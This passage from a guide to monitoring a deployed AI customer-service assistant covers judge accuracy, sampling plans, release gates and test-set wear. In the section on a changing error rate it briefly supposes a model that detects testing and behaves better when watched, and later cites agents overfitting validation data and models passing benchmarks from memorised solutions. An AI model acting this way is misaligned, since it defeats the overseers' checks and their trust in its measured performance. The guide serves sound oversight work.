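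On maths questions, where the judges' rates for the two models were more similar, the corrected scores still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind when the models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats similar rates as necessary but not sufficient for sharing them between models. Fiedler recommends that anyone publishing results from a judge state whether they corrected the scores, which model's outputs humans judged, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with intervals. If those figures look bad, the remedy is to make a weaker claim, not to look for a method that gives a better answer.

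### What the judge can't see

Some errors can't be detected from the reply alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't include this information. A judge that read only the reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them included a range of $100–$300 per square foot.

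Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had checked against source documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which random guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it scored lower without the documents than the cheapest judge did with them.

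The researchers wrote down 83 testable predictions before running the experiments. Of the 81 they tested, only 32 met the thresholds they had set, and most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed. The gap between judges with and without the source held up across datasets and judges, but it was small for some material, such as long documents.

The company can check for this problem with the verdicts it already has. It can run its judge on the tuning part of the reference set with and without the returns policy, and see how many of the missed errors the judge catches when it has the policy. It may not need to supply the whole policy. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, giving the judge only the sentences most relevant to each claim, 11% of the source, preserved 98% of its sensitivity, though with slightly more false alarms.

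A reference answer can replace the source for some questions but not others. On questions with a single correct answer, judges scored 0.92 with that answer and 0.85 with the source. On news summaries, a judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when given only the source article, and 70% when given a good human-written summary as well, probably because a correct sentence can be missing from someone else's summary. So the company can give its judge "14 days" for a question about the return period, but for a complaint about poor service it should supply the policy and the order record instead of a reference reply.

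The judge's evidence can also go out of date. If the company extends the return period to 30 days in January and the judge still has the old policy, it will flag correct replies and pass replies that say "14 days". Its rates from October would not reflect these errors.

A blind judge is more dangerous if the system acts on its criticism. Kumar and colleagues had models write responses to instructions with requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit. The responses met 84% of the requirements. After the models revised them using criticism from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, the responses met only 70%. When the models were told to revise without any criticism, the responses met 87%. The judge's criticism led the models to fix 90 failures but break 331 requirements that they had already met.

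Hiding only the detailed requirements from a judge did nearly as much damage as hiding the whole task, which few companies would do. When the judge saw a question but not the source material, the loss was smaller, from 77% to 73%, about the same as when the model was told to revise without any criticism. When given the source, one judge improved the answers on all three tasks tested, but another made the arithmetic slightly worse.

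### Judges that see another verdict

An automated judge may be swayed by a suggested answer, much as a human reviewer is. Ravideshik and Kejriwal showed automated judges a system's decision that two database entries did or didn't match, and asked them to score how well the evidence supported it. If you pick one correct and one incorrect decision at random, a good judge should nearly always give the correct one the higher score. With the system's decision visible, the judges did so between 12% and 87% of the time, depending on the judge and the data. Detailed instructions to reason from the evidence didn't solve the problem.

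The researchers also had the same models classify pairs of entries as matching or not, without showing them the system's decision. In the best conditions, the models separated matching from non-matching pairs almost perfectly. This suggests that they could do the task and that seeing the decision interfered. But the question had also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of hiding the decision.

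In another test, Ravideshik and Kejriwal reversed the displayed decision and left the evidence unchanged. Between 53% and 99% of the scores moved by more than 2 points out of 10. As they acknowledge, these shifts alone don't prove anchoring, because a good judge should change its score when a correct decision becomes an incorrect one. Another of their signs of anchoring is doubtful for a similar reason. The judges gave higher scores to "no match" decisions, but most of those pairs had been put together at random, so "no match" was almost always correct and deserved a high score.

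Hiding the other verdict takes so little effort that the company should do it anyway. Its judge can answer the customer's question from the policy before reading the assistant's reply, and it shouldn't receive an earlier checker's "passed" label. If such a label is added to the judge's input after validation, the sensitivity measured without it no longer applies.

### Setting a confidence threshold

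Many judges can give a confidence score with each verdict. The company could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to people, which requires a threshold. To choose one, it runs the judge on replies with known verdicts, tries a range of thresholds, and counts how many replies people would have to read and how many errors would get through. Suppose the first round looks like this at one of the thresholds:

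| Judge's verdict | Replies | Wrong replies |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Passed with low confidence | 210 | 16 |
| Passed with high confidence | 700 | 4 |

People reading the flagged and low-confidence replies would find 76 of the 80 errors in 300 replies. Staff should choose the threshold on the tuning part of the reference set and check it on the frozen part, as with the judge's instructions.

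Udayagiri and colleagues tested how many labelled examples it takes to choose a confidence threshold. Their system used a cheap program to label emotions and passed its least confident cases to a language model rather than a person. They simulated choosing the threshold from a small labelled sample, 200 times for each sample size, and compared the result with the best threshold found using all the labels. With 200 examples, the typical loss was 0.3 to 0.6 points of F1. In the worst tenth of trials, it was at least 1.4 to 2.9 points, depending on the dataset. The combined system still beat each of its parts alone in 76–88% of trials.

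A small sample is enough for a company that wants good average performance, because many thresholds give almost the same F1 score. Showing that very few errors get past the threshold takes a larger sample. If the company had labelled only a random 200 of its 1,000 replies, there would be about a 41% chance that the sample contained none of the four errors in the bottom row, which would make the threshold look perfect. Even with no errors among the roughly 140 confident passes in that sample, the rule of three would only show that the error rate among confident passes is probably below about 2%.

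A threshold also works only if the judge is less confident when it's wrong. The emotion program's confidence was fairly accurate on average, but on one dataset it didn't choose "neutral" for any of the 686 test utterances. The company's judge has a similar problem with gift cards. It has the rule wrong, so it may pass a wrong reply with complete confidence, and no threshold will send that reply to a person.

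## When full review can give way to sampling

Once the company has measured its judge, it will want people to stop reading every reply. It then has to decide when that is safe and what should make people start again. Factory inspectors faced the same decision, and in 1943 Harold Dodge of Bell Laboratories published an exact rule for it, called a continuous sampling plan. The rule works well for a process that stays the same, but the company can't adopt it as it stands because a system that learns is supposed to change.

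### Dodge's rule

Under Dodge's plan, inspectors start by checking every item on the line. When they have found i good items in a row, they switch to checking a random fraction f and let the rest through. As soon as they find a bad item, they go back to checking everything until they have found another i good ones in a row.

The company could set i = 100 and f = 0.1. Reviewers would read every reply before it went out until they had found 100 right ones in a row, and then read a random tenth. They would correct any wrong reply they found, and return to full review if they found one while sampling.

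*Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) gives formulas for the long-run results. Let p be the incoming error rate (the share of replies that are wrong before review), and let q = 1 − p.

Suppose reviewers need to read u(k) replies on average to find k right ones in a row. They first need k − 1 in a row, and then one more reply. If that reply is wrong, which has probability p, they start again from zero:

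u(k) = u(k − 1) + 1 + p × u(k)

u(k) = (u(k − 1) + 1) ÷ q

Since u(0) = 0, applying this i times gives the average length of full review:

u = 1/q + 1/q² + … + 1/q^i = (1 − q^i) ÷ (p × q^i)

The sampling phase is simpler. Reviewers read 1/p replies on average before they find a wrong one, and 1/f replies go by for each one they read, so the average length of sampling is:

v = 1 ÷ (f × p)

In one cycle of both phases, u + v replies go by and people read u + fv of them. The average fraction they read is therefore:

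F = (u + fv) ÷ (u + v) = f ÷ (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

A share 1 − F of the replies goes out unread, and a share p of those is wrong, so the outgoing error rate is p(1 − F).

| Incoming error rate | Average length of full review | Average length of sampling | Share of replies read | Outgoing error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 130 replies | 2,000 replies | 15% | 0.42% |
| 2% | 327 replies | 500 replies | 46% | 1.1% |
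| 5% | 3,360 replies | 200 replies | 95% | 0.25% |
| 8% | 52,000 replies | 125 replies | 99.8% | 0.02% |

The outgoing error rate is highest when the incoming rate is moderate. When the assistant makes few errors, people read few replies, but there is little for them to miss. When it makes many, reviewers hardly ever find 100 correct replies in a row, so they read almost every reply and correct the errors. At an incoming rate of around 2%, errors are fairly common and more than half of the replies still go out unread. The outgoing rate peaks at about 1.09%, when the incoming rate is 2.07%. Dodge could therefore promise a limit on the outgoing error rate without knowing the incoming one, which is useful to a company that doesn't know how often its assistant makes errors.

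The last row shows the assistant's error rate in its first round. At that rate, reviewers would read about 52,000 replies before they could start sampling. Under ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2011), if full inspection goes on for too long, the supplier has to improve the production process, and the customer may stop accepting the product. The company should likewise fix the assistant instead of hiring more reviewers.

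The promised limit depends on reviewers correcting errors before customers see them. If reviewers read the replies a day later, the outgoing error rate is p, and the company can use the rule only to decide when to read more. Tired reviewers also weaken the limit, because an error they miss doesn't trigger a return to full review.

A run of 100 correct replies does not show that the assistant is good, because the reviewers keep reading until they get such a run. An assistant that is wrong 5% of the time will eventually produce one. If the reviewers had chosen the 100 replies in advance and found no errors, the rule of three would suggest an error rate below about 3%.

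### When the error rate changes

Dodge assumed that the process was "in control". *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959) defines this as every item having the same probability of being bad, independently of the others.

The assistant's replies meet neither condition. Errors cluster because an assistant that misreads a new policy may get every question about it wrong. The error rate also changes whenever the company retrains the assistant or the assistant stores a new lesson.

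Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit when the process is out of control, though a different one from Dodge's. If reviewers select each reply for sampling with probability f and correct the errors they find, the limit is:

(1/f − 1) ÷ (1/f + i) = (10 − 1) ÷ (10 + 100) ≈ 8.2%

That compares with 1.1% when the error rate is constant. It is also slightly worse than the assistant's 8% error rate in its first round, so it is close to worthless as a guarantee.

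In *Markovian Decision Models for the Evaluation of a Large Class of Continuous Sampling Inspection Plans*, White (1965) calculated such limits by treating nature as a decision maker who can submit bad items at any time. Hryniewicz describes an all-knowing "evil demon" who tries to outsmart the inspector. If a demon controlled the assistant, it would give 100 right replies during full review and then only wrong ones. Reviewers reading a random tenth of replies would, on average, first catch the tenth wrong one, so nine would go uncaught. The demon would then give another 100 right replies before repeating the pattern. Nine uncaught errors in every 110 replies is an error rate of 8.2%.

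Hryniewicz finds this scenario hardly realistic and prefers a 1964 model by Hillier, in which the error rate suddenly jumps and stays high. Dodge's plan works well in that case. Each wrong reply has a one in ten chance of being sampled, so on average nine get out before reviewers find one, whatever the new error rate is. At an error rate of 5%, reviewers find the first one after about 200 replies on average. Hillier's formula limits the expected number of errors that get out in any stretch of replies. With i = 100 and f = 0.1, the limit is 1.09% of the number of replies in the stretch, plus about 8.4.

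The demon is less far-fetched for a learning system than for a production line, because a company can reproduce its behavior by accident. If staff hold back each update until the assistant has had a clean run, and each update brings a burst of new errors, those errors always arrive when people are reading only a tenth of the replies. A model that can detect when people are testing it, and behaves better then, would resemble the demon even more closely.

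The company can protect against the demon by making i larger, but reviewers must then read many more replies. To lower the limit to 1% with f = 0.1, it needs i = 890, and reviewers would read 91% of replies even if the assistant's error rate were a steady 0.5%.

A plan from Girshick, who designed the Census Bureau's checks on punched cards, gives the same protection with much less reading. As Hryniewicz describes it, inspectors divide the items into segments of k and check one random item from each. When they have found m bad items, they count the segments they have sampled. If the count has reached N, they continue sampling. If it is lower, they first check every item in enough of the following segments to make up the difference. The outgoing error rate stays below (1 − 1/k) × m/N, however the incoming rate changes.

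With k = 10, m = 1 and N = 90, that limit is also 1%. For each plan, the table shows the share of replies people would read if the error rate were steady, and the worst outgoing error rate if it weren't.

| | Dodge, i = 100 | Dodge, i = 890 | Girshick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share read at 0.5% errors | 15% | 91% | 17% |
| Share read at 2% errors | 46% | nearly 100% | 54% |
| Share read at 5% errors | 95% | nearly 100% | 80% |
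| Limit when the error rate can vary | 8.2% | 1% | 1% |

Girshick's plan requires less review because the amount of full review doesn't depend on what reviewers find. Under Dodge's plan, a single error at reply 889 makes them restart the count. But Girshick's reviewers return to sampling on schedule even if they have just found dozens of errors. When the assistant's error rate is a steady 5%, about 1% of outgoing replies are wrong under Girshick's plan, compared with 0.25% under Dodge's plan with i = 100. For an assistant that changes often, the reduced workload seems worth the additional errors.

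### Reducing review in steps

Under Dodge's plan, people never read less than a tenth of the replies, however good the assistant becomes. Multi-level plans let them read fewer. After i correct replies in a row at rate f, reviewers drop to f², then f³, and so on. After an error, they go back up one level in the basic version and return to full review in the tightened version.

Suppose the company uses a tightened plan with i = 100 and two sampling levels, 10% and 1%. At an error rate of 0.5%, people read 2.5% of replies instead of 15%, and the outgoing error rate rises only from 0.42% to 0.49%. At 2%, they read 26% instead of 46%, and the outgoing rate rises from 1.1% to 1.5%. At 5%, the extra level makes little difference because reviewers seldom reach it.

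Sampling greatly reduces the work of review, but it can let many wrong replies out when something changes. When reviewers check 1% of replies, an average of 99 wrong ones get out before they find one, compared with nine when they check 10%. ASTM forbids using its multi-level plan for critical defects, the kind likely to endanger people.

In another modification, which Dodge published with Torrey in 1951, inspectors who find a bad item keep sampling and return to full inspection only if they find another within the next k sampled items. With k = 100 and a 2% error rate, the company would read 31% of replies instead of 46%, and 1.4% of outgoing replies would be wrong. After the first error, the company also knows that it may soon need more reviewers.

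### What should bring full review back

By the time a wrong reply turns up in the sample, others have usually gone out. Industrial standards therefore also require full inspection after certain events, even if nobody has found a defect. *MIL-STD-1916*, a US military standard, allows sampling only while all units have the same configuration and come from stable production. Inspectors must go back to checking every unit if either condition fails, production stops for more than three operating days, or they find a bad unit in the sample.

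ASTM explains what ends stable production. Its examples include innovation, significant changes in materials, strikes and retooling. Most of these have a fairly close equivalent in a deployed AI system:

| On a production line | In the company's assistant |
|---|---|
| Retooling or a new design | A new model, retraining or rewritten instructions |
| A new specification | A new returns policy, or a stricter rule for what reviewers count as wrong |
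| Different materials | New kinds of input, such as Christmas returns or questions in another language |
| A stoppage of more than three operating days | A long outage, after which customers may be asking about different things |

New kinds of input are the easiest to miss because they can arrive without anyone at the company doing anything. Gift-card questions can rise from 2% to 10% of traffic while the assistant's code and the policy stay the same. The company has to monitor the mix of topics and decide in advance how big a shift counts as a change.

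Full review can be limited to the topics that need it. ASTM lets inspectors run a separate plan for each kind of defect, and the company could keep a separate count for each topic. If only the returns policy changes, people go back to reading every reply about returns and keep sampling the rest. Separate counts also make it clear when a topic hasn't been tested. With a single count, there is about a 13% chance that 100 replies in a row include no gift-card question, in which case a clean run provides no evidence about gift cards.

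These rules are hard to apply to a system that keeps changing. Cursor's update cycle for Composer takes about five hours, and an assistant with a memory may change after every conversation. If each change restarted the count, reviewers could never start sampling. ASTM makes an exception for routine adjustments that compensate for tool wear, and the company could make a similar one for small additions to memory. It should write the exception down beforehand and limit how many small changes can accumulate before people read everything again. It could also group its updates into monthly releases and keep the assistant unchanged between them.

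Some errors are too serious for ordinary sampling. If inspectors following *MIL-STD-1916* find a critical defect in a sample, they must check every unit since the last good one. If a reviewer finds a reply that reveals another customer's address, the company should check at least as far back, and probably search all earlier replies for the same fault.

Any rule for resuming full review also requires people to do the reviewing. ASTM allows continuous sampling only where enough staff and equipment are nearby to start full inspection quickly, and production slows down until the inspectors are ready. A company whose assistant sends 100,000 replies a day would need more than 400 reviewers, and it can't bring them in at short notice. Instead, it needs a way to reduce the number of replies that need review, such as sending customers to human staff or limiting the new version to a small share of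 customers.

### Random checks behind a good judge

A company with an automated judge is likely to have people read only the replies that the judge flags. In Dodge's terms, this sets f to zero for every error the judge misses. The average length of sampling is 1/(fp), which is infinite when f is zero, so no missed error can trigger a return to full review. Measuring the judge's sensitivity beforehand doesn't help, because that sensitivity may fall when the assistant or the questions change.

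If people also read a random tenth of the unflagged replies, they spend about six hours on every 1,000 replies and should find about two of the judge's 20 misses. Because finding one miss is normal with this judge, the company needs a threshold for resuming full review. Six misses found per 1,000 replies is a reasonable threshold, because people would find that many or more less than 2% of the time if the judge's miss rate had not changed.

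The company can justify checking a smaller share of unflagged replies when errors do little harm, but it shouldn't stop checking them altogether. Someone will eventually propose stopping, because the checks will seem more pointless as the judge improves. If the judge missed only four errors per 1,000 replies, reviewers would read for more than seven hours for each error they found. But an update could then introduce a new kind of error that the judge can't detect. If that error affected 2% of replies, reviewers checking a tenth of unflagged replies would find one after about 500 replies in total, and reviewers checking 1% would find one after about 5,000. If they had stopped checking, they wouldn't find it at all.

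Factories had a version of this arrangement, with people doing the judge's job. ASTM requires a "checking inspection" even while a crew is inspecting every item. A second inspector takes random samples of what the crew has passed, at rate f or higher. If the inspector finds a defect, the crew's count of good items returns to zero and the supplier must improve the crew's work. After a second defect, the customer may stop accepting the product.

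Sampling works only if reviewers choose the unflagged replies at random. ASTM advises inspectors to vary the interval between samples. This prevents a fault that recurs regularly from being missed every time, and neither the assistant nor its developers can predict which replies people will read.

### Published rules in Utah

Under published schedules, physicians in Utah's prescribing pilots move from reviewing every case to monthly spot checks after set numbers of patients. Two pilots under one state office can't show how common such rules are among companies that deploy AI.

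The Doctronic schedule is based on the number of patients, not on consecutive correct results as in Dodge's rule. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement lists measures for the first phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no required score. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) requires "consistent safety" before the second phase but doesn't define it numerically. The schedule also has no rule for returning to an earlier phase. The state can modify or cancel the pilot if the system misses its safety benchmarks, so a return to full review depends on officials' judgment.

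Officials can use information that a formula leaves out, and a fixed score might have been arbitrary for a system nobody had tried before. But without a stated score, it is easier to lower the standard when everyone involved wants to move on. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* partly addresses this by saying that the office expects companies to report publicly when they changed phase and which benchmark results triggered the change. Companies should also compare how often reviewers disagree with the AI with how often reviewers disagree with one another.

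About seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. The article describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but under the agreement physicians still review every decision in that phase.

It also reports that the first physician reviewer agreed with the AI's renewals in 91% of cases. When that reviewer wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case, which brought the share of renewals that at least one physician found appropriate to 97%. Since only disputed cases went to a second physician, this step could only raise the approval rate.

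Under Dodge's rule, if every case outside the 91% counted as an error, physicians would have to review about 139,000 renewals on average to find 100 good ones in a row. If only the cases outside the 97% counted, they would have to review about 670. Any company that adopts a rule like this therefore has to define an error before it starts counting.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians considered 31% of its escalations overly cautious. That may well improve patients' access to their medicines, but it would also change how the AI decides. Under *MIL-STD-1916*, a change in configuration would restart full inspection, but the agreement's schedule doesn't require the patient count to restart. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of this kind of "scope creep", in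 which vendors significantly change an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received.

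## Reusing the reference set as the system changes

If people return to full review only after an update goes live, customers may already have seen its new errors. The company can catch some of these errors by testing the new version on its reference set before release. This works less well each time, because repeated use makes the set a less reliable test and its verdicts go out of date.

### What the old verdicts can still test

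Suppose the company retrains its assistant in November and tests the new version on the 200 ordinary questions in its frozen set. For 120 of them, the set includes a reference answer such as "14 days", so staff can score the new reply directly. For the other 80, the set has only a verdict on the old assistant's reply. That verdict still applies if the new reply is identical and the facts haven't changed. If 20 of the 80 meet both conditions, someone has to judge the other 60 replies, which takes two hours.

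The old replies are still useful for testing a revised judge, but they don't show how well it catches the new assistant's errors, which may be of a different kind. Measuring that requires human verdicts on the new replies, and 60 replies will contain only about five errors.

### The release gate

The company could set up a release gate like SIFT's. Suppose the old assistant answered 184 of the 200 questions correctly, or 92%. The 95% margin of error is:

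1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.8 percentage points

The company might release any update that scores at least 92%. An update with a true accuracy of 90% would still pass about one time in five. If the assistant sends 100,000 replies a month, that would mean 2,000 more wrong replies every month. The same rule would also have a more than 40% chance of blocking an update that was exactly as good as the old version. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points takes about 710 cases, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 2,800.

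### Comparing both versions on the same cases

The company can get more from its 200 cases by looking at how each answer changed. Suppose the new version gets 180 right:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 176 | 8 | 184 |
| Old version wrong | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

On 188 questions, both versions were right or both were wrong, so those questions can't show which version is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 12. The update broke eight answers and fixed four. If it had made no difference overall, each of the 12 would have been equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of at least eight breakages is:

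(495 + 220 + 66 + 12 + 1) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 19%

The two-point drop could therefore easily be chance. Testing both versions on the same 200 questions still helps, because the margin of error on the difference is 3.4 points, compared with 5.6 if each version had answered a different 200. With 800 questions in the same proportions, the update would break 32 answers and fix 16, and the probability would fall to about 1.5%.

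A gate can block only updates that are probably worse, or it can allow only updates that are probably better. The update in the table would pass the first kind of gate and fail the second. To pass the second kind at the usual 5% significance level, an update that changed 12 answers would have to fix at least 10 of them.

The stricter gate can reject many real improvements. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had two language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrites that scored better on a small set of questions. On a question-classification task, requiring a significant McNemar result left the models 7.4 and 12.3 points less accurate than accepting any higher score. The company could reserve the stricter gate for updates it doesn't urgently need and accept weaker evidence for a fix to a serious known error.

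### Errors that need their own counts

Suppose another update fixes ten answers and breaks two, but both broken answers reveal another customer's address. The update would pass even the stricter gate. The company should count critical errors like these separately and block the update if there is even one.

In Pioneer Agent, Atreja and colleagues allow an update to a deployed model to break at most two previously correct cases of any kind, however many it fixes. They chose a count instead of a percentage because a percentage would allow more breakages on a larger test set, and because even one systematic failure deserves investigation.

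This limit could block most improvements to a system whose replies vary a lot. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) revised the instructions of an agent that writes research reports. The agent's average score on 500 new tasks rose, but 147 individual scores fell while 287 improved. Tasks were scored on a scale rather than as right or wrong, so some of those falls may have been trivial. A company can measure normal variation by running the old version twice and counting the answers that change between right and wrong.

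A general test set usually has too few cases of any one kind. The company's 200 questions include only about four on gift cards, and perhaps none that might lead the assistant to reveal an address. The company could write 300 questions of that second kind. If the assistant reveals no addresses in its answers, the rule of three puts the rate of leaks on such questions below about 1%.

Separate counts also produce false alarms. If the company tests ten topics at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will seem to have got worse when none has. For less serious errors, a bad count should lead someone to read the replies, not block the update automatically.

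### How a test set wears out

A frozen reference set becomes less reliable with repeated release tests because staff keep the versions that happen to suit its particular questions. The best tuning score overstates a judge's accuracy for the same reason.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues used random data to show that reusing a held-out set can inflate scores on it. They gave a simulated analyst 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, because the analyst had already used that set to choose the attributes.

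The researchers' solution, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out set:

1. The analyst asks for a figure, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the program calculates it on both sets.
2. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training result. The analyst learns only that the results are close.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out result with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
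4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, which makes it harder to infer the exact held-out result by asking repeated questions. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout correctly showed that the classifier was close to useless. In another experiment, where some attributes did predict the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

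The method's main drawback is that it needs a lot of data. According to the researchers' formula, the company would need more than six million held-out cases to guarantee with 95% confidence that ten answers were all within 4 points of the truth, even with a budget of one. The experiment used looser settings that worked with 10,000 cases, but its answers could be off by about 4 points. With 200 cases, the noise would hide the differences the company is looking for.

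### How much wear happens in practice

Research on image recognition suggests that reusing a test set can degrade it much less than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark that researchers had been competing on for almost a decade, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11–14 percentage points lower on the new set.

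Although scores were lower on the new images, the models' order hardly changed. Each point of improvement on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old images, the later models should have lost most of their advantage on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, but acknowledged that they couldn't rule out a form of overfitting that lowered every model's score equally.

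Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) tested the effect more directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 image and language classifiers and compared choosing training settings on the test set with choosing them on separate data. Using the test set inflated scores, but usually by less than the normal variation between runs, and it barely changed the models' ranking. However, they tried only 30 random combinations of settings per run, which left little room for fitting the settings to individual test questions.

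The evidence for large language models is less reassuring. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems to match GSM8k, a popular maths benchmark. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems, while the leading models showed little or no drop. Two models that predated GSM8k did about equally well on both sets, so the new problems don't seem to have been harder. The drops probably occurred at least partly because models had seen GSM8k problems in training, which is different from developers choosing versions by their scores.

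Hu and Tang isolated the effect of choosing versions by their score. In their main experiment, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on a reused set of 16 questions than on 600 new ones. With a reused set of 256 questions, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. A set of 200 questions is much closer in size to the larger set, but an automated system that tries hundreds of changes could make its scores unreliable sooner than staff who test one update a month.

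Limiting what developers see also helps. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* by Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), AI agents developed models while learning only whether each attempt beat the best so far. They did about as well as agents that saw full scores. But when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, validation results were more than 10% better than results on new data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

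Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, designed a gate that reports only which change it accepted, if any. It uses a paired test like McNemar's and requires stronger evidence as the number of past decisions grows. They compared it with a simple rule, always accepting the highest-scoring change, in 30 runs that used the same 2,000 test cases for 200 rounds. The simple rule accepted 75 changes that didn't really help, about a fifth of the total, while the gate accepted none. Both methods still ended with almost the same improvement, 7.04 points for the simple rule and 7.02 for the gate, so the bad changes seem to have done little lasting harm.

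Such a gate would be too strict for the company's 200 cases. With a 5% overall limit on mistakes and one candidate per update, the first update would pass only if at least 11 of the 12 changed answers were fixes. By the tenth update, after four acceptances, even 12 fixes out of 12 wouldn't be enough.

Reporting separate counts for different errors can wear out the test set faster, because it gives developers more information about the set. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that in the worst case, the number of test cases needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria. The paper demonstrates this weakness with deliberate attacks that used thousands of submissions, but leaves open how often it occurs in ordinary development. The company can keep its privacy count but tell developers only that an update failed, then have them look for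 the cause in the tuning part of the reference set.

Testing on a few unused cases can show how much the score on the old set overstates improvement. Hu and Tang found that testing the first and latest versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported improvement. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so this test would detect a large overstatement but not a small one.

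### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified shows that a carefully checked test set can lose its value within two years. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented the set as a more reliable test of whether AI models could fix real software problems. Three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set.

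OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that many tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited problems |
|---|---|
| Tests required details that the problem didn't specify | 35.5% |
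| Tests checked for features that the problem didn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description. A model could fix the problem correctly and still fail because it used another name.

OpenAI audited only problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. This selection also made the audit good at finding tests that rejected correct solutions and poor at finding tests that accepted wrong ones.

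The other reason was leakage, meaning that test problems or their solutions had got into training data. The problems came from public software projects, which many AI developers use for training. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini reproduced one problem's wording and solution when given only its identification number. A model that has memorized the original solution can even pass an unfair test, because the solution contains details that the problem description left out.

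OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then found similar faults in it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Engineers found that for 9.4% of the tasks, the most common problem was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. Models were already passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones.

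The company's tests can fail in the same ways. A program that looks for "14 days" would reject "two weeks", and it could pass a reply about the wrong item. Staff should therefore read every reply that fails the gate and a random sample of those that pass.

Frozen questions can leak when the assistant stores a test conversation in its memory, or when an employee pastes a failed case into its instructions. The company can search the memory and instructions for text from the frozen set. It can also change details in some questions, such as the date a parcel arrived. If the assistant answers the original question correctly but gets the changed version wrong, it may have memorised the answer rather than learned the returns policy.

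### When a correct verdict becomes wrong

A policy change can also make the release gate favour an out-of-date assistant. Suppose ten of the 200 frozen questions depend on the return period, which goes from 14 to 30 days in January. An assistant that answers everything correctly under the new policy scores 95%, while one that still gives the old return period but is otherwise perfect scores 100%.

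The company can update the ten reference answers, or it can store the October policy with those questions and supply it whenever it runs the test. With the second option, "14 days" remains the correct answer, but the test only checks whether the assistant can apply a policy it is given, not whether it uses the current one. The company would therefore also need new questions about the January policy.

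The questions themselves can become unrepresentative. ImageNet dates from the late 2000s, and Recht and colleagues point out that cars and mobile phones have changed a lot since then. They avoided this problem by choosing new images from a similar period. That suited a replication, but a company that wants to know how its assistant performs now needs recent questions. If gift cards have grown from 2% to 10% of traffic, the October questions give them too little weight.

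Reviewers' standards may change too. When Recht and colleagues asked workers to select images for the new test set, they mixed at least six of the original images into each group of 48 so that they could compare how often workers accepted old and new images under the same conditions. They also built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled images, which differed in how often workers had accepted the images they contained. Average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the easiest and hardest sets. A company that replaces its questions should therefore expect scores to change even if every new verdict is correct.

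### A maintenance routine

The company could keep its reference set useful with a routine like this:

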